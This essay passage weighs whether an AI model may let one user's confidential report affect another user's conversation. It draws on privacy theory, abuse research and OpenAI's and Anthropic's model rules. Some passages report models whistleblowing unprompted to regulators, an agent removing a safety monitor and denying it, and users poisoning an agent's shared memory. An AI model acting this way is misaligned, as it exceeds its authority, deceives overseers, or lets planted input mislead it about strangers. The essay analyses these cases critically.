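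Callisto makes both tricks harder by requiring a university email address and having a lawyer review every match before telling anyone. A service open to the public would need something similar, such as an anonymous credential that limits each person to one report about any given man. Requiring three reports would also make abuse harder, but in Ayres and Unkovic's simulation it left almost every report sealed.

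Finally, somebody has to decide which reports belong together. Ayres and Unkovic give the example of two students who complain about the same professor. One says that he demanded sex in return for a grade, and the other that he makes inappropriate jokes in lectures. If the agent treats the complaints as a match, the student with the more serious complaint may have almost as little support as if she had complained first. If the agent keeps them apart, both may stay sealed while the professor threatens someone else. With A and B, the operator would similarly have to decide whether a question about a shift should unseal a report of a threat.

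## Should an assistant ever act on what another user told it?

Suppose user A tells an assistant that her former partner threatened her, and user B asks it when a woman's shift ends. Even if the operator could be certain that B is the former partner, someone would still have to decide whether what A said may affect how the assistant treats B, and whether A may learn what B said. Neither user agreed to that, but A may be in danger.

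### Three views of what users are owed

Some people think that nothing a person tells an assistant should affect anyone else's conversation. Geist, the Canadian law professor who compared chats with an assistant to private messages, comes close to this view. He is writing about companies reading chats, not comparing them, but few people would want their phone company to check one customer's texts against another's. He favours a law that makes companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them, rather than more reporting.

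The Catholic Church has a strict rule of this kind. A priest may not reveal what he hears in confession, and canon law also forbids him to use it against the penitent, even if nobody could find out where it came from. If B confessed that he was looking for A, the priest could urge him to stop but couldn't warn her. The rule is harsh, but penitents can rely on it because it has no exceptions. A similar rule for assistants would also give A some protection, since she has more to fear than most people if her words reach the wrong person.

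AI companies have never promised complete confidentiality. A clause in OpenAI's privacy policy of March 2026, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI · Privacy Policy (ROW)* (2026), lets the company disclose personal data without notice if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to protect the safety of its users "or others". The clause also covers protecting the company's own rights and property. Few people read these terms, but anyone who confides in ChatGPT believing that nobody else will ever see their words has misunderstood them.

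Others would let the operator act when a threat is grave and specific. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, argues in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that the police should hear about a serious threat even if it isn't imminent. But she calls a duty to report every suspicion "just not workable", because the police couldn't handle the volume and much of the behaviour reported would be harmless. She doesn't discuss comparing accounts. If her standard applied there too, an employee could look at B's account once A had described a credible threat, but couldn't search everyone's chats for men like B.

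The philosopher Sissela Bok gave a general argument for this middle position in 1983. She took confidentiality seriously because it protects people's control over their secrets and makes it easier for them to seek help. But she argued that these reasons can't justify silence when an innocent person faces violence. The court in *Tarasoff* had reached much the same conclusion about therapists.

A broader view is that a company that can prevent a killing has a duty to do so. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said after the Tumbler Ridge shooting that it "looks like" OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent it. According to The Canadian Press, he supported a consistent national threshold for reporting people who plot and threaten violence. Some victims' families want the courts to hold OpenAI liable for failing to act. Eby and the families are concerned with warning signs that OpenAI had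 already found in one account. But if a company mustn't ignore a warning in one account, it is fair to ask why it may ignore a warning split between two accounts.

One answer is that ignoring a danger is different from not looking for it. Someone who sees a child drowning must help, but doesn't have to patrol every pond. Searching would also intrude on other users even if it found nothing, because the company would have to go through what they had confided. Owen and Hayes also object that mandatory reporting relies on a last resort that works only once harm is imminent, and they would put more weight on how companies design their products and assess the risks.

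If B's intentions were certain, I suspect few people outside the strictest camp would want A to remain unaware. People mostly disagree about how many innocent people's chats a company may examine to find this pair, and whether an exception for murder would later be extended to other cases.

A's permission would remove part of the difficulty. The assistant could ask A whether the operator may use what she told it to protect her, and how to reach her safely. It can't ask B for permission without alerting him, so using what he told it needs a stronger justification.

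### Judging a flow of information by its setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity in 2004 and developed it in *Privacy in Context* (2010). On this theory, people lose privacy when information about them moves in a way that breaks the norms of the setting where someone shared it, rather than whenever it moves.

Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is shared, such as "in confidence". A doctor may send a patient's test result to a specialist. Sending the same result to the patient's employer changes only the recipient, but it breaks the norms of medicine.

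Breaking a norm counts against a new flow of information but doesn't rule it out. Nissenbaum also asks how the flow affects people's interests and wider values such as freedom, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. Under the theory, some changes can therefore be acceptable even if people didn't expect them.

If the operator showed B what A had said, it would break the terms on which she confided and defeat her purpose, which was to stay safe. She may not have expected a trained reviewer to read her account either, but giving it to one could help keep her safe.

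B's question is harder to classify. It is about A, so a warning would send information to the person it concerns. If B phoned the clinic to ask when A finished work, a sensible receptionist would tell her about the call. If he asked his lawyer, the lawyer would probably keep quiet unless A seemed to be in serious danger. An assistant resembles both, and people haven't used assistants long enough to agree on which comparison is right. Contextual integrity can't settle the question yet because it relies on established norms.

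The theory is more helpful on whether the assistant should answer B. A clinic shares its schedule with staff so that they can run the clinic. Passing one employee's hours to her former partner breaks the norms of that workplace, whether or not he has ever threatened her. The assistant can decline for that reason, without using anything A said.

### Warning A, confronting B, or calling in a person

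Courts use a different test, proportionality, when a government limits someone's rights. The measure must have a legitimate aim, advance it, intrude no more than necessary, and do enough good to justify the harm. A's safety is a legitimate aim, but the possible responses differ widely in how well they meet the other three requirements.

| Response | How it could help A | How it could endanger A |
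|---|---|---|
| Warn A | She can change her shift, stay elsewhere or call the police | B may read the warning, or A may confront him |
| Confront B | He may give up | He learns that A has told someone about him |
| Refuse B | He loses one source of help | A refusal caused by her report may reveal it |
| Ask a human reviewer to read both chats | Someone can check the match and find expert help | Help may come too late, or the police may act without consulting her |

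Confronting B is the worst of these responses. It might deter a man acting on impulse, but it could enrage one who was not, just as he was trying to find her. In 2003, Jacquelyn Campbell and colleagues compared 220 women killed by their partners or former partners with 343 abused women in the same American cities. Separation was associated with a higher risk of being killed, particularly when the man was controlling. Telling such a man that his former partner has been talking about him could easily fail the requirement to advance her safety.

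Warning A could save her life, but only if the warning reaches her and nobody else. For a study published in 2018, Diana Freed and colleagues spoke to 39 survivors of domestic abuse and 50 professionals. They found that abusers often own their partners' devices and accounts or know the passwords, so B may be able to read a warning in A's chat history. A warning based on a wrong match would terrify A for no reason and might lead her to accuse an innocent man.

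The assistant can give A safety advice without using what B said. If anything justifies a warning based on B's question, it is the urgency, because B asked about tonight.

Refusing to help B does little harm if he is innocent, since he can phone A or ask a relative. But using A's report to justify the refusal fails the necessity test, because the assistant can decline to track a private person's movements without it.

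A reviewer can check whether A and B are who they seem to be, and can ask A what she wants before calling the police. A may know that a visit from officers would make B more dangerous, or that he has a court hearing the next morning. But if a reviewer needs six hours and B can reach the clinic in twenty minutes, there may not be time to ask her. The operator would have to decide in advance when a reviewer may act without her consent.

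### A model acting alone

A model in B's conversation could apply these tests too, but it can't see a court order, hear how frightened A sounds or check whether her story is true. Her account may be honest or exaggerated, or it may be delusional, as a lawsuit against OpenAI alleges another woman's story was. A reviewer starts with the same uncertainty but can look for evidence outside the chat.

People would also learn to plant accusations. Someone who wanted to obstruct a rival could tell the assistant that the rival was violent. In abusive relationships, the abuser may make the first accusation. The psychologist Jennifer Freyd describes a pattern in which people accused of abuse deny it, attack the accuser and claim to be the real victim. If B told the assistant that A was stalking him, it might refuse to help A find out where he was, even if she only wanted to avoid him. A lie to a chatbot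 is also rarely a crime, unlike a false report to the police.

A planted accusation could affect other users as well as mislead the model. Shen Dong and colleagues showed in 2025 that an ordinary user could insert malicious records into an AI agent's shared memory just by sending it carefully worded requests. When another user later asked something related, the agent retrieved those records and could give a wrong answer. In one test, the attack could make an agent that worked with medical records look up the wrong patient. If an assistant carried A's words into B's conversation, any user might be able to influence a stranger's conversation.

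Keeping A's report out of the reply wouldn't necessarily keep it secret, because B could learn something from the refusal itself. Suppose the assistant refuses questions like his 10% of the time when nobody has accused the person asking, and 90% of the time when somebody has. Before he asks, B thinks there is a 20% chance that A has reported him, which is odds of one to four. A refusal is nine times as likely if she has, so his odds become

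(1/4) × 9 = 2.25,

or a probability of about 69%. If he asks on three separate days and the assistant refuses each time, his odds rise to 729/4, and he can be more than 99% sure, provided the refusals are independent. He could also ask the same question from a friend's account to check whether the question itself was the problem.

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference, a property that holds when one user's actions make no difference to what another user can observe. An assistant that treats B differently because of A's report violates noninterference, however carefully it phrases its answer. If it refuses questions like B's from everyone, it satisfies noninterference at least for those questions, so the safest refusal is one that doesn't depend on A's report.

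Even if B were innocent, he couldn't appeal, because the assistant couldn't explain its refusal without exposing A. He might face the same suspicion in every later conversation without anyone at the company knowing.

Models have also acted too boldly on limited evidence. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the model sometimes emailed regulators or journalists about apparent fraud if it had the tools and instructions to show initiative. Anthropic warned that this could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. That incident didn't involve reporting users, but it is a reason not to rely solely on a model's own account of its decisions.

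### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules cover

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026 has five main values, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents as a basis for judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. One of the values, care, includes attention to the circumstances of people affected by the model's work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). B's request affects A, so this value supports refusing him, but it doesn't follow that the model should have access to what she said.

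The Spec also adopts contextual integrity by name. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes its example of a woman who has told the model that she is pregnant. When she later asks for a message to her colleagues, the model mustn't reveal the pregnancy. She wants to change the restaurant (Loupia, 2026, *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*), so the pregnancy could easily seem relevant.

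The model should not use or mention information merely because it is available, and should consider whether it is out of date, open to misinterpretation or unsuitable for the audience. It should also distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. Both rules would be useful if a model ever had access to A's report, since "she says he threatened her" is very different from "he is dangerous".

Cornelißen reports that the model should answer fully and correctly when asked how it used context. If A's report had influenced the answer to B, and B asked why, the model could hardly follow this rule without exposing A. The rule makes sense when the context belongs to the person asking, but it would become dangerous when the context included a secret report from someone else.

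The pregnancy example is also an easy one. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A harder example, though still one that involves only one user's history, would be a man who admitted last month that he had followed his former wife and now wants help with a friendly email to her sister.

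The Spec has long been fairly strict about private information. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the model was supposed to refuse requests for private or sensitive details about people, even if the details were available online. It could give out a mayor's office number but not her personal one. Mowshowitz notes that the highest-ranking rules in the newest version put more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private information. A's hours would probably count as private when the person asking is a former partner, though the clinic's opening hours would not.

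The Spec gives the model much less freedom to intervene. An earlier version, from February 2025, instructed the model not to act on its own against harms outside its task, such as by whistleblowing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that models should pursue on their own. According to Mowshowitz, the October version lets the model warn people that they are making a mistake but not replace their judgment with its own, and the model should support human oversight. Constantin adds that OpenAI admits its current models don't fully follow the Spec, so users can't treat it as a guarantee.

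Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, reaches a similar position, though it puts more weight on character and judgment than on rules. It includes privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should consider. It accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could in principle be right, even without permission, but tells Claude to essentially rule this out for now because Claude's judgment isn't good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society hasn't prepared for AI whistleblowers.

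The constitution also distinguishes between avoiding harm in Claude's own work and stepping in to prevent harm that nobody asked Claude to address. It puts many limits on the second. If someone's life is at risk, Claude should still refer the user to emergency services or give basic safety information. It should also tell users what it can't help with, even when it can't explain why. So Claude could refuse B without giving a reason, but it shouldn't pretend to help while deliberately giving him a bad answer.

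Neither company's rules directly address how a model talking to one user should handle something another user told it in confidence. Normally the situation doesn't arise, because conversations are isolated from each other. The rules are also mainly for models, so they don't settle what the companies' monitors and employees may do. A user who reads that Claude won't report anyone could wrongly conclude that Anthropic won't either.

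### When people share an assistant

Everything so far assumes that A and B have separate accounts. If they still lived together, they might share an account with a single history and memory. A might ask about women's refuges on Monday, and on Tuesday B might get a suggestion based on her question. This could happen without a cross-account monitor or a human reviewer, because the service would treat them as one user.

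Freed and colleagues found that abusers often control accounts. Separate profiles would help, but the person who pays may be able to read or delete any of them. Voice recognition could help a smart speaker tell people apart, but it wouldn't stop the owner from opening the history. A child who tells a family assistant that a parent hits him faces the same problem, and an automatic alert to the account holder could put him in more danger.

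One partial remedy is to keep private memory out of shared spaces. When OpenAI introduced group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025, it didn't let the assistant use members' personal memories there or create new ones from the group's conversation. This is more reliable than giving the model everyone's private information and relying on it not to reveal any.

Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues tested that kind of discretion in 2025. They gave models invented users with more than 100 personal details each, and tasks for which only some of those details were appropriate to share. As the number of tasks rose from 1 to 40, the share of details that GPT-5 had wrongly revealed rose from 0.1% to 9.6%. When the researchers ran the same prompts five times, the share reached 25.1%. Newer models may do better, but a household makes thousands of requests, and a single slip might put A in danger.

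Workplaces are different because the employer usually controls the service and already has duties to its staff. If a nurse tells a hospital's internal assistant that a colleague has threatened her, and the colleague then asks it for her rota, the hospital could reasonably want its security staff to know about both conversations. But the same access would let a manager find out who had been asking about unions or how to report misconduct. Employees need to know before they type anything how confidential their conversations with the assistant will be.

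Anthropic's constitution allows an operator to give some users more authority than others, as a company does with its staff. That authority can determine who may change a rota, but not who may learn that a nurse is frightened, because a manager with authority over her shifts might be the person she fears.

A connection between people is sometimes easier to justify when they share an assistant. If A's clinic uses an assistant to answer calls from the public, she can ask her manager to keep her hours private. The clinic can then instruct the assistant never to give out any employee's shifts and to pass such questions to reception. When B calls, the assistant refuses him as it would anyone else, and the receptionist can tell A that a man was asking about her.
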